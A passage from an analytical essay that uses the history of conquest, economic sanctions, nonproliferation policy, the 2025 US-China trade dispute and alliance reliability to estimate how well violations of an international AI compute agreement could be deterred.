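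This explains why small seizures persist, which a simple norm against conquest cannot. But it is hard to refute with data on conquest, because it would fit either fewer conquests or better-disguised ones. Peace treaties provide a better test. If O'Mahoney is right, states should now sign them only when they do not need outsiders to accept the terms, or when outsiders have some other reason to accept them. The treaties signed since 1945 fit this prediction. For example, Egypt and Israel agreed in 1979 to return to their earlier border, with an American guarantee. But there are only about seven such treaties, so the test is still weak.

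### Whether a conquered country still pays

Economic explanations hold that states lost interest in conquest because it brought in less. The usual version of this argument is that modern nationalism makes a conquered people too expensive to rule. Peter Liberman challenged it in a 1996 book, *Does Conquest Pay?*, with evidence from five occupations of industrial societies:

- Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany, 1914–18
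- the Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–24
- the Japanese empire, 1910–45
- Western Europe under the Nazis, 1940–44
- Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, 1945–89

Liberman found that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and extract a great deal of wealth. Where an occupation did not pay, as in Belgium during the First World War and at first in the Ruhr, he blamed the occupier's lack of ruthlessness. If he is right, economic growth makes conquest more tempting, because richer countries have more to plunder.

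Liberman's calculation leaves out the cost of the fighting and any retaliation by other states. He agreed that conquest usually doesn't pay once these are included. His calculation is like estimating the gain from violating an agreement without subtracting the penalty.

*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) raises two objections. The first is that Liberman's sample has a selection effect, because it includes only occupations in which the invader won and gained enough control to start extracting wealth. It leaves out populations that fought hard enough to keep an invader out, and these would probably also have been hard to rule. The Nazis found France easy to exploit, but that is weak evidence of how they would have fared in Britain.

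Brooks also disputes the Soviet case, the only one from after 1945. RAND estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of gross national product in 1980, with 64 per cent of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that the country was still subsidising its East European allies by $17 billion a year. Liberman countered that these allies spent more than that on their own armies, which served Soviet security. Brooks doubts that the armies were loyal or capable enough to be worth the money. His view seems more plausible, since Moscow gave up the empire soon after 1988.

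Brooks then argues that changes in production have made rich countries less worth conquering. Firms spread their production over many countries, rely more on alliances with other firms, invest abroad more easily, and depend more on knowledge. A conqueror of Taiwan, for example, would capture TSMC's chip factories but not ASML, the Dutch company that supplies them, and many of the engineers might leave. Firms can also buy or build factories abroad, so states have less need to conquer them.

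These arguments are plausible for advanced economies, and Brooks applies them only to those economies. But they cannot explain most of the decline, because the changes in production came largely after the mid-1970s, and attempts to conquer whole states had become rare well before then. Poor countries also survived, even though they had few multinational supply chains to protect them.

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, also conclude that the material or ethnic value of a territory largely cannot explain why states have seized disputed land since 1945. They argue that those responsible often want to be seen taking the land, and that military officers' career incentives are often the cause. If so, a seizure can benefit the people who order it without benefiting the state. The prospect of a loss that deters a government as a whole may then fail to deter part of it.

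The difficulty of ruling a hostile population fits the data better, because it predicts that states will go after empty land, as they increasingly do. But seizing empty land is also less likely to start a war, so the trend supports Altman's explanation too. Data on garrisons help to separate the two explanations, because a few soldiers make an island much harder to seize without bloodshed but no harder to govern afterwards. The share of conquest attempts that target undefended places has also roughly doubled, which suggests that the fear of war matters at least as much as the difficulty of occupation.

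### Nuclear weapons, alliances and the United States

Nuclear weapons can make a war of conquest suicidal. If they were the main reason for the decline, states with nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector should have been safe from conquest, and other states should not. Protected states have mostly been safe, and no state has tried to conquer a nuclear power outright. But Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Pakistani forces occupied posts in Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. In both cases the attacker seems to have judged the territory too remote or too small to provoke a nuclear response.

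The second half is less convincing. Ukraine had neither nuclear weapons nor a defensive alliance when Russia invaded, but the same is true of most African states, and few of those have permanently lost land to a neighbour. Nuclear deterrence can explain peace between the great powers much better than the survival of small, unprotected countries.

American power might have protected some of them. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, whose book *State Death* is a source for *what's the difference?* (2022), attributes the decline partly to the norm against conquest and partly to the United States' enforcement of it. Monica Hakimi makes a similar point in the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*. The United States promised to defend dozens of countries and sometimes acted for others, such as Kuwait in 1990–91.

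If American enforcement were decisive, conquests should fail when Washington opposes them and succeed when it does not. The record is mixed. Britain expelled Argentina from the Falklands largely through its own efforts. Turkey was an American ally when it invaded Cyprus, and it kept the territory it took. Washington opposed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, but Russia kept Crimea. The United States has probably saved particular countries, but its choices about when to act do not match very closely which conquests failed and which succeeded.

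The UN Charter, nuclear weapons and American leadership all date from about 1945, so comparing the years before and after cannot show which of them mattered. Comparing targets is more informative, because whole countries and defended places became less common as targets while empty and unguarded places did not. The explanation that best fits this pattern is that states fear a large war, above all with the owner of the land, who has the strongest reason to fight and will usually do so at once. Conquest therefore stopped being worthwhile where it was likely to start such a war, but states kept trying it elsewhere.

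### Russia's gains and their price

Russia has tried both limited and full-scale conquest in Ukraine. In 2014 it took Crimea almost without a fight, then used a referendum to justify the annexation. Outside powers protested and imposed limited sanctions, but did little else. In 2022 Russia tried to take the whole country, which led to the largest European war since 1945.

Russia still holds roughly a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea and the part of the Donbas it has controlled since 2014. Holding and extending this territory now causes Russia extremely heavy casualties. It suffered more than 54,000 in October 2026, according to Ukrainian figures reported in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found evidence that Russian forces captured or consolidated 53 square miles that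 month, though they lost more ground than they gained. That is about 1,000 casualties per square mile captured or consolidated. The ratio is only a rough measure of the losses needed to take territory, because Ukraine has an interest in a high count and many of the casualties fell where Russia was defending. Russia was still losing ground in late November, when *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) recorded a sixth weekly net loss of territory in a row, though the smallest of the six.

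By any ordinary measure, Russia has lost more in taking this land than the land is worth, even before counting sanctions. But Russia's leaders decided to invade in February 2022, when they appear to have expected a quick victory. Losses that a government does not foresee cannot deter it, and the same would be true of penalties in an AI agreement.

Russia may yet have its conquests recognised, unlike earlier conquerors. *The Price of Peace in Ukraine*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, argues that recognising a new border could serve Ukraine's interests, since the hope of recovering all its territory collapsed with the failed counteroffensive of 2023. That may be right for Ukraine, but recognition would also remove one of the few lasting penalties for conquest.

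Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back* (reprinted by Vandenbroeck in *Ukraine Today*), says the norm against conquest, a pillar of the international order, is now crumbling. Fazal judges the norm by how other states respond when one breaks it. Many countries have kept normal relations with Moscow, and the United States has declined to name Russia as the aggressor in UN votes. When Azerbaijan took over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, hardly anyone reacted.

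Fazal thinks small seizures may harm the norm against conquest more than large ones, because each gets a weaker response and makes the next seem more normal. The mild reaction to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 may have helped lead to its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If Russia had attacked only the Donbas that year, it might have ended up with much the same land and provoked far less opposition. Fazal expects few invasions as bold as Russia's. More small moves against weak targets are likelier, such as Venezuela acting on its claim to much of Guyana.

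The norm against conquest still has some influence, since states that break it usually offer an excuse. Putin claims that Ukraine is not a real state, and Rwanda denies any involvement in the M23 rebels' fighting in Congo. Fazal would consider the norm dead once states stopped offering such excuses. China might also enforce a version of the norm after satisfying its own territorial claims, because disorder would harm its trade.

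American policy is now the larger worry. Chatham House's *Greenland, Venezuela, Iran* (2026) refers to a "new expansionist US foreign policy". A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order* warns that geopolitical pressure could replace law in territorial disputes well beyond Greenland. If American enforcement mattered as much as Fazal thinks, seizures should now become larger and more frequent. If Altman is right that states mainly fear war, Russia's casualties should discourage imitators even if Russia keeps the land. It is too early to tell which will happen.

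### How far the comparison with AI holds

A land seizure is almost impossible to hide, because the owner knows what is missing and satellites can detect the troops. The history of conquest is therefore mostly evidence about whether anyone responds and how much the response hurts the aggressor. Responses to small seizures have often been weak, even though nobody doubted what had happened. An AI agreement would face the same reluctance to respond, and some violations would also go unnoticed.

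Land can also be given back. The old borders returned after Argentina left the Falklands and Iraq left Kuwait. A state that has trained a forbidden model can promise to delete it, but others would struggle to confirm that no copy survives, and the engineers would still know what they had learned. Worse, the gain may grow by itself, because a forbidden model might speed up the research behind its successor, whereas an empty island does not help its new owner take the next one. When a war over land ends in a peace accord, the normal outcome is now a return to the situation before the war, but that may be impossible after a state breaches an AI agreement.

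Refusing to recognise the gain would also work less well for AI than for conquered land. Part of land's value depends on whether others will buy its produce or invest in it, but a model runs equally well whether or not foreign governments approve of it. O'Mahoney notes that legitimacy matters less to states that can enjoy their gains without outside help, and a state seeking a military or research advantage from AI would be in that position. The threat would be more effective against a company that hoped to sell its model abroad, because members of a deployment agreement could keep a forbidden product out of their markets.

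AI agreements also have no close equivalent to the state whose land is invaded. If states avoid large conquests mainly because the victim will fight, deterrence depends on someone who suffers directly and responds immediately. A breach of an AI limit harms every other party a little, or exposes them all to a danger that they may not agree exists. This is less of a problem in a treaty dominated by two powers, because each is the other's natural enforcer, but a breach by a third country might have no obvious enforcer.

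Small breaches of a compute limit would resemble small land seizures in some ways. A rival would hesitate to abandon the agreement over a training run slightly above the threshold, just as few governments would go to war over a rock. The immediate gain could also be small. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute needs. At that rate, a run 20 per cent over the limit gives a state about two months' advantage over waiting for better algorithms. But a state that raised its runs by 20 per cent at a time, and met no response, would be training at six times the original limit after ten steps, which is worth about 20 months.

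This assumes that the number of operations measures how serious a breach is, which often won't be true. A forbidden research project on a few chips might find a much more efficient training method, so a very small breach could have a huge effect. This would be like seizing an islet that turned out to control the whole coast. An enforcer that ignored breaches below a certain size would therefore take a bigger risk with AI than with territory.

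The history of small seizures suggests that violators would probably prefer acts that others could not easily call a breach, in places that nobody was guarding. Under the MIRI draft, these could include using clusters too small to be monitored, exploiting the vague restrictions on research, and disguising training as routine service. Altman and Lee's finding about officers' careers suggests that a laboratory director or a military agency might gain from a breach even if it left the country worse off. Sanctions on the country might not deter them.

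A small garrison protects an island mainly because an attacker has to fight it and so can't pretend that nothing serious has happened. Resident inspectors could do something similar for a data centre. They could not stop a government from expelling them, but expelling them would turn an ambiguous breach into an open one.

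## Do sanctions leave violators worse off, and do they change what states do?

Governments that would not fight over another country's land may still punish the state that took it by cutting trade, finance or aid. These economic sanctions are also among the main punishments in the MIRI draft. They could deter violations by making the violator lose more than it gained, or by making it give up the gain. Losses and changes in behaviour need separate evidence, because a state can lose a great deal under sanctions without changing what it does, or give way before it has lost anything.

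The earlier calculation of S, a violator's loss compared with complying, assumed that a timely response also takes away whatever the violator gained. An embargo doesn't do that, since a country that can no longer buy foreign goods still has the model it trained. Suppose sanctions cost the violator c, and there is a chance q that it gives way and surrenders its gain. On average, then,

**S = c − (1 − q) × (G − 1),**

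where G − 1 is, as before, the extra gain from an unanswered violation. If sanctions cost less than the part of the gain that the violator can expect to keep, S is negative, and violation pays even when others are certain to respond.

### How often targets give way

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. The third edition covers 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. Some had more than one phase or target, which makes 204 observations, and sanctions at least partly succeeded in 70 of them, or 34 per cent. Each observation gets two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. Hufbauer and his co-authors multiply the two scores and count a result of 9 or more as a success. Sanctions can therefore count as a success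 if the goal was partly met and they helped modestly.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through the 40 successes that the second edition had claimed among 115 cases. Pape credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of what the other side demanded, if the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and if nothing else explains the concession better. Only five of the 40 met this standard:

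- Force settled 18 of them, through conquest, military threats or foreign-backed coups. India, for example, conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948.
- In eight, the target made no meaningful concession.
- Six were commercial disputes, such as arguments over compensation for seized property.
- Three were impossible to decide.

The five remaining successes are mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada decided in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador kept three murderers in prison in 1987. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and Nepal agreed to consult India on defence. Pape also removed 30 cases from the full list because they were duplicates or weren't sanctions, which left five successes in 85 cases, or 6 per cent.

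Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that the book assessed whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, but Pape had criticised it as if it assessed whether they caused the outcome. Pape defended his findings in the same exchange, in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as success. Pape's rule may be too strict where a target gave way to economic and military pressure together, because he usually attributes the result to force. But it is more useful for an AI agreement between nuclear powers, whose governments would want to know what sanctions can do when war is ruled out.

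A larger dataset, *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), records 1,412 cases, including 567 in which a government only threatened sanctions. The success rate ranges from 27 to 56 per cent, depending on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success and how one treats cases with unknown outcomes. The New York Times (2022) reported that in a newer collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, governments imposing sanctions had completely achieved 35 per cent of their aims. Two of the economists behind the database, Yoto Yotov and Constantinos Syropoulos, warned that any such figure involves subjective judgement.

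| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with at least modest help from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 85 cases, 1914–1990 | Target conceded and nothing else explains it better | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | Target gave way fully or partly | 27% |
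| Morgan and colleagues | The same cases | Target gave way or negotiated a settlement | 41% |
| Morgan and colleagues | The 1,024 with a known outcome | Target gave way or negotiated a settlement | 56% |

None of these averages describes a dispute over AI between the United States and China. Almost half of Morgan and colleagues' cases are purely about trade, where a government has less to lose by conceding. In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions succeeded half the time when the demand was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, but only 31 per cent of the time when the aim was to weaken a country's military. They worked in 46 per cent of cases between friendly states and 19 per cent between antagonists, and seven of the nine successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. Democracies gave way 47 per cent of the time and autocracies 28 per cent.

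The sanctioning side's economy was also usually far larger than its target's, about 105 times as large in the median case. The book warns against expecting sanctions to work as well on very large, stable and hostile autocracies. A q of 34 per cent is therefore probably much too high for a violation by a great power.

### Threats that work leave few traces

These figures may still understate what sanctions do, because most of them leave out states that gave in early or never misbehaved. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) explains that sanctions hurt both sides, so both would rather settle before sanctions start. A target that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede at once. A government that would rather drop its demand than impose sanctions should never threaten them. If each side knew exactly what the other would do, every threat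 would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions.

Governments therefore impose sanctions mainly on targets that were unusually willing to resist. Judging sanctions only by these cases introduces a selection effect, because it leaves out the states that the threat of sanctions deterred.

If the theory is right, threats should succeed more often than sanctions. The older data were barely enough to test this, since only five of the 116 episodes Drezner examined ended with a threat. Four of those five were complete successes. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* has 11 such cases, nine of them successful, but Hufbauer and colleagues suspect that these were easy victories over states already inclined to change course.

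The larger dataset shows a smaller difference. Morgan and colleagues count 576 successes if settlements are included, 262 of them at the threat stage. The success rate is 46 per cent for cases that never went beyond a threat and 37 per cent for those in which a government imposed sanctions. Threats probably succeed more often than this suggests in trade disputes, where governments make them in public. The rate for security disputes is harder to know because, as Drezner notes, both governments have reasons to keep a threat secret. The target doesn't want anyone to see it yield, and the government making the threat may not want to embarrass an ally.

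Threats of sanctions also work much better when the expected economic cost to the target is higher, according to *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, a dataset from the University of Amsterdam. Carrying out one threat may make the next more believable, as Clifton Morgan told The New York Times, so sanctions that fail against one violator could still help deter another.

Drezner's theory also predicts a long deadlock when the two sides cannot compromise on the issue and both expect further conflict, because each fears that a concession now will weaken it in the next dispute. Washington and Beijing expect many more disputes. They could compromise on the size of a training run, for example by letting a violator keep some chips under stricter inspection, but it is hard to see how they could compromise on whether to delete a model.

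### Did the prospect of sanctions stop nuclear programmes?

Deterrence is hard to observe because the deterred act never happens. Researchers can test for it by checking whether states with more to lose from sanctions behaved differently from others, and whether the difference appeared only after the threat became believable. Nicholas Miller did this for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014).

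In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off countries seeking nuclear weapons, and the United States began to impose such sanctions regularly. Miller expected this to matter most to states that depended on the United States for trade, aid or protection. He compared countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, assembled a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and examined the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. From the late 1970s, the states that depended on the United States became less likely to start a weapons programme. The states that still tried were mostly isolated, inward-looking regimes, and sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way. Looking only at these regimes would make the policy seem ineffective, because it would leave out the decline among dependent states.

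According to a Brown University profile of the researcher Nicholas Miller, states began nearly a dozen nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple afterwards.

Other changes in the same years could also explain part of this. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), reviewers of Miller's later book broadly accept that American sanctions limited the spread of nuclear weapons. But Julia Macdonald points out that the countries exporting nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, which made the materials harder to buy. The effect of this is difficult to separate from the effect of fearing punishment. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which restrained its own allies in a tacit bargain with Washington. If the United States had let its allies build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its allies do so too.

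Neither objection explains why dependent states in particular changed, so Miller's result is probably the best evidence that the prospect of sanctions can prevent a violation. It also indicates that the method stops working without such dependence. South Korea relied on American troops and trade. Neither the United States nor China depends on the other in a comparable way, although Chinese laboratories have relied on American chip designs.

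Coe's objection is encouraging for a treaty between two great powers. If the United States and China both wanted an AI agreement to last, each could threaten the states that depend on it, and no third country could escape pressure from one by turning to the other.

The threat of sanctions may also be becoming less effective. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that this is happening to American nonproliferation policy as a whole. Miller (2019) stresses that a state must also believe that sanctions will end if it complies, since otherwise it has no reason to give way. He recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, and not withholding it over unrelated disputes. A 2024 paper from the French institute Ifri adds that other states now see the United States as a less trustworthy partner in such deals, and cites Iran, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine.

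### What sanctions cost the target

Hufbauer and colleagues estimate the cost of sanctions to a target by multiplying the trade or finance it lost in a year by a fraction that reflects how easily it could find substitutes. After Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in 1935, the League of Nations imposed limited sanctions. In six months Italian exports fell by $56 million and imports by $72 million, a combined rate of $256 million a year. Italy had large stocks and other suppliers, so Hufbauer and colleagues count 30 per cent of that as a real loss. They add $9 million lost on forced sales of gold, for a total of $86 million, or 1.7 per cent of Italy's gross national product (GNP).

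The fraction is a matter of judgement, and the book tries to err on the high side. Even so, most losses are small. They exceeded 2 per cent of GNP in just over a quarter of the observations and reached 10 per cent or more in 14 episodes. The average was 1.4 per cent before 1985 and 3.3 per cent afterwards, leaving out Iraq. It probably rose because powerful states increasingly sanctioned very small countries and became less willing to sanction significant ones.

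Sanctions usually hurt more when more countries take part. In a 2015 study of 160 countries between 1976 and 2012, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated that UN sanctions reduced a target's yearly growth in output per person by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points for about ten years. US sanctions reduced it by only 0.5 to 0.9 points for about seven years. The comparison isn't perfect, because the UN tends to sanction countries that are already at war, but the difference is large. UN sanctions would be little help against the United States or China, the two main parties to an AI treaty, because both can veto them in the Security Council.

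After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, almost every country stopped trading with it. Pape estimates that the embargo cost Iraq 48 per cent of its GNP for more than five years. Iraq still left Kuwait only when an army drove it out, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

Targets also reduce the damage by rationing, finding substitutes and smuggling. Britain grew more dependent on imported food between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, but its ability to cope with shortages grew faster, so blockades never starved it into surrender. Governments can also shift the harm onto people with no power. Under the sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia, black workers' incomes fell while white living standards rose.

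Aid from friendly countries can more than offset the losses from sanctions. When the Soviet bloc cut off Yugoslavia in 1948, Yugoslavia lost the equivalent of 3.6 per cent of its GNP a year, but the West then sent so much aid that Hufbauer and colleagues estimate a net gain of 2.5 per cent.

The two sides also disagree about whether targets that lose more are more likely to give way. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, again without Iraq, the average loss was 3.3 per cent of GNP in successful cases and 1.6 per cent in failures. Pape found no significant relationship in his recoded data. Eight targets lost 4.6 per cent or more, and the only two that arguably gave way, Nepal and Lesotho, had lost the least of the eight. But the whole sample has only five clear successes, so his test could easily have missed a real effect. It is better evidence that large losses do not guarantee success than that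 they make no difference.

### Russia since 2022

Russia has a much larger economy than most sanctioned states, and it faced a much broader coalition than usual. Within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others had frozen about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut large Russian banks off from the main international payments network, and banned exports of advanced technology, including chips. The EU later stopped buying most Russian oil, and the G7 countries tried to cap the price others paid for it.

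Before the invasion, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Russia's economy to grow by about 5 per cent over 2022 and 2023 together. In April 2022 it predicted that output would fall by 8.5 per cent that year. Output fell by a little over 1 per cent in 2022, then grew by about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2023 the economy was only about 2 per cent smaller than the IMF had forecast before the invasion.

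That gap is a poor measure of the damage from sanctions. High oil prices in 2022 and heavy military spending both raised output, so sanctions probably reduced it by more than 2 per cent. Output also includes tanks and shells, which don't raise living standards. Growth figures also leave out the frozen reserves, which were worth about a sixth of a year's output. But some of the damage came from the war itself, which killed many workers or drove them abroad.

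Trade with third countries explains much of Russia's resilience. India bought very little Russian oil before 2022, but within two years Russia was supplying more than a third of its oil imports. Russia's trade with China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023. European exports to Kyrgyzstan and Armenia rose several times over, far beyond what those countries could use, and many of the goods went on to Russia. Western chips continued to reach Russian arms factories through traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia had to sell its oil at a discount and pay middlemen for parts, but this trade prevented the collapse that many had predicted.

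The strain on Russia's economy has grown with time. The central bank kept its interest rate at 21 per cent for the first half of 2025, economic growth slowed to about 1 per cent that year, and the government's oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and at the start of 2026 Russia raised its value-added tax to help pay for the war. Lower oil prices and a shortage of workers contributed to these problems, so not all of them are effects of sanctions.

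Sanctions have made Russia poorer than it would have been, but they have not changed its policy. It was still fighting in November 2026. Western governments had threatened severe sanctions before the invasion, but Russia invaded anyway, perhaps because the response to its seizure of Crimea had been so mild.

The leak of chips through third countries is the most relevant part of this history for AI, though smuggling may be a smaller problem for AI than it was for weapons. A missile needs a few chips, often ordinary ones, while a large training run needs many thousands of the most advanced chips, which fewer firms make. Smugglers would therefore have to move far more hardware and get it from fewer sources.

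### When the target can hit back

Russia's countermeasures, such as cutting gas supplies to Europe, hurt the coalition but did not make it back down. In 2025, however, the United States backed down at least partly in response to China's countermeasures. Because that dispute was about trade, Pape would call it a trade war and not count it as a sanctions case. It is still the best recent evidence of what happens when the two countries most likely to lead an AI agreement try to punish each other.

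In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China answered with tariffs of 125 per cent and began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and carmakers, weapons makers and many others need the magnets. Shortages followed, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week in May. That month the two governments agreed to reduce the new tariffs to 30 per cent on Chinese goods and 10 per cent on American goods.

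The second round was more directly about technology. At the end of September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which would have covered many products made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese material. President Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he met President Xi in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest export controls for a year. The United States also halved one of its earlier tariffs, while China kept its licensing system from April.

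American negotiators thus temporarily gave up an export restriction meant to keep advanced technology from Chinese firms, the kind of penalty an AI agreement would probably need most. If China violated such an agreement, it would know that retaliation had worked before. The United States would know this too if it were the violator, and could retaliate against its accusers through the dollar, its software companies and its military alliances.

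China also found other buyers. Its exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but its total exports rose by more than 5 per cent.

### How large a loss could an AI violator expect?

The method that Hufbauer and his co-authors used for Italy gives a rough estimate of what a complete break in trade would cost the United States and China. The two countries exchanged goods worth about $580 billion in 2024. If each country's real loss were 30 per cent of that, it would be about $175 billion a year, or just under 1 per cent of China's output and about 0.6 per cent of America's.

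This figure is probably too low. It leaves out finance, a sudden break would do more harm than a gradual one, and a magnet or a chip can be worth far more to a factory than its price, as Ford discovered. But even if the true loss were five times as large, it would be about 5 per cent for China and 3 per cent for the United States, and the country enforcing the agreement would also bear its own loss.

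These percentages can stand in for c only if a state values an agreement in proportion to its national income. That is a crude assumption, and a generous one for sanctions. A government that joined mainly to avoid catastrophe or defeat would care less about lost income. With that warning, the formula at the start of the section gives the cost that sanctions would have to impose before violation stopped paying, if others were certain to respond:

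| Extra gain from violation, G − 1 | Cost needed if 34% of violators give way | Cost needed if 5% give way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% |
| 1 | 66% | 95% |

The dispute between Hufbauer and Pape matters less here than it might seem. Even at the more optimistic success rate, average sanctions, which cost 3.3 per cent, would deter a state only if violating the agreement was worth at most about 5 per cent more than keeping it. To deter a state that expected violation to be worth 50 per cent more, sanctions would have to do between two-thirds and all of the damage the embargo did to Iraq. No coalition could do that much damage to the United States or China without enormous harm to itself.

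The earlier examples used 0.3 as a moderate loss. That was too high for a great power facing only sanctions, and S may well be negative. A loss of 0.3 is plausible only if the response also takes away the gain, for example by shutting down the data centre before the run ends.

Sanctions are also slow. The clear and arguable successes that Pape identified took 14 months on average, while a large data centre could finish a training run far above the MIRI limit in about four months.

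Sanctions look more promising against violations that bring small or gradual gains, such as many breaches of a deployment agreement. A company that needs foreign customers, or a government using AI in a forbidden way for a minor advantage, might well lose more from sanctions than it gained. Sanctions also look more promising against states that depend on others for chips, cloud computing or protection. Like the dependent states in Miller's study, they might be less likely to start a forbidden project if they expected to lose these things. An agreement could strengthen that expectation by naming the trade penalties in advance.

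Sanctions could also cut off a violator's access to new chips and the machines that make them, which would make its next forbidden training run harder even if it never gave in. Pape would call this economic warfare because it weakens the target instead of persuading it. It works best on a state that has not yet stockpiled chips or built its own factories, so the threat weakens each year that China's supply chain grows.

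## Will states bear the cost of punishing a violator?

Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a war would hurt them far more. Each government decides whether to respond only after the breach has happened, so r, the chance that others respond to a breach they have detected, depends on whether they think a response is worthwhile at that point. In the earlier example of a state that could double its payoff by cheating, with a penalty of 0.3 and 90 per cent of violations detected, r had to be about 85 per cent. The record of military alliances suggests that states are rarely that dependable, though it probably makes them look less dependable than they are.

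### Why each state would rather leave it to others

When one state punishes a violator, every state that wants the agreement to last benefits, including those that did nothing. Each state therefore hopes that another will do the punishing, which economists call the free-rider problem. Suppose ten states each value stopping a breach at 3, and stopping it costs 10 in total. Together they would gain 30, but a state that acted alone would bear the full cost of 10 to gain 3. If all ten split the cost evenly, each bears 1 and comes out 2 ahead. A state that stays out while the other nine split the cost comes out 3 ahead.

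Adding enforcers can make a response less likely even when any one of them could afford to act alone. Suppose there are n such states, acting costs c, and each gains b if somebody acts, where b is larger than c. If all of them behave alike, each acts with a probability that leaves it indifferent between acting and waiting, which means that the chance of none of the others acting must equal c/b. The chance that at least one state acts is then

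**r = 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).**

If acting costs an enforcer 30 per cent of what it gains, a single enforcer always acts. The chance that at least one enforcer acts, r, is 91 per cent with two enforcers, 84 per cent with three and 74 per cent with ten. These figures are too pessimistic about large groups, because real governments can talk to each other and agree on who pays. They still suggest that a treaty with many members and no obvious enforcer could be weaker than one between two rivals.

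Even a single enforcer may be tempted to let the violator off. In the earlier repeated game, with a discount factor of 0.9, two states that keep their agreement forever get 30 each. If one cheats and both then abandon the limits, each can expect only 10 from then on, so both would gain by forgetting the breach and starting again. This temptation to renegotiate makes the threat ineffective, because a state that expects its rival to forgive it after a year gets 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 by cheating, compared with 30 by complying.

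Game theorists have therefore looked for punishments that the punisher would not want to drop. For example, the violator could have to comply for a year while the injured state is free of the limits. The violator then gets 5 in the year it cheats, 0 in the year of punishment and 3 a year after that, which is worth 29.3, slightly less than complying. The injured state gets 5 instead of 3 during the year of punishment, so it has no reason to forgive. The violator also does better by accepting the penalty (27) than by refusing for a year and then accepting it (25.3). In a compute agreement, however, this punishment would mean letting the injured state train above the limit, which might create the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Compensation in money or chips would be safer.

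### How often allies fight when called on

Military alliances provide the largest body of evidence on whether states keep promises to respond when doing so would hurt them. In the earliest counts, from the 1980s, only 23 to 27 per cent of states had joined their allies in war.

In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) pointed out that many treaties require much less than this. Some apply only to a named enemy or region, and others only require a state to stay neutral. They counted a promise as honoured if the ally did what the treaty required, and as broken if it stayed out when it had promised to fight, or fought against its partner. By this rule, states honoured 74.5 per cent of their commitments between 1816 and 1945.

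The political scientists Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann later applied the same rule to the years from 1816 to 2003 and found that allies honoured their promises 50 per cent of the time. For defence pacts, in which states promise to help an ally that is attacked, the rate was 41 per cent. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, counted 59 tests of alliances in their data before 1945 and 43 since. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95 per cent for defence pacts without giving a period. This is probably the rate since 1945, because six successes in 43 tests would produce that figure. If so, allies honoured about 61 per cent of their defence pacts before 1945.

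| Count | Period | What it covers | Promises honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two early counts | 19th century to 1965 | Whether states joined their allies in war | 23% and 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | What each treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts | 41% |
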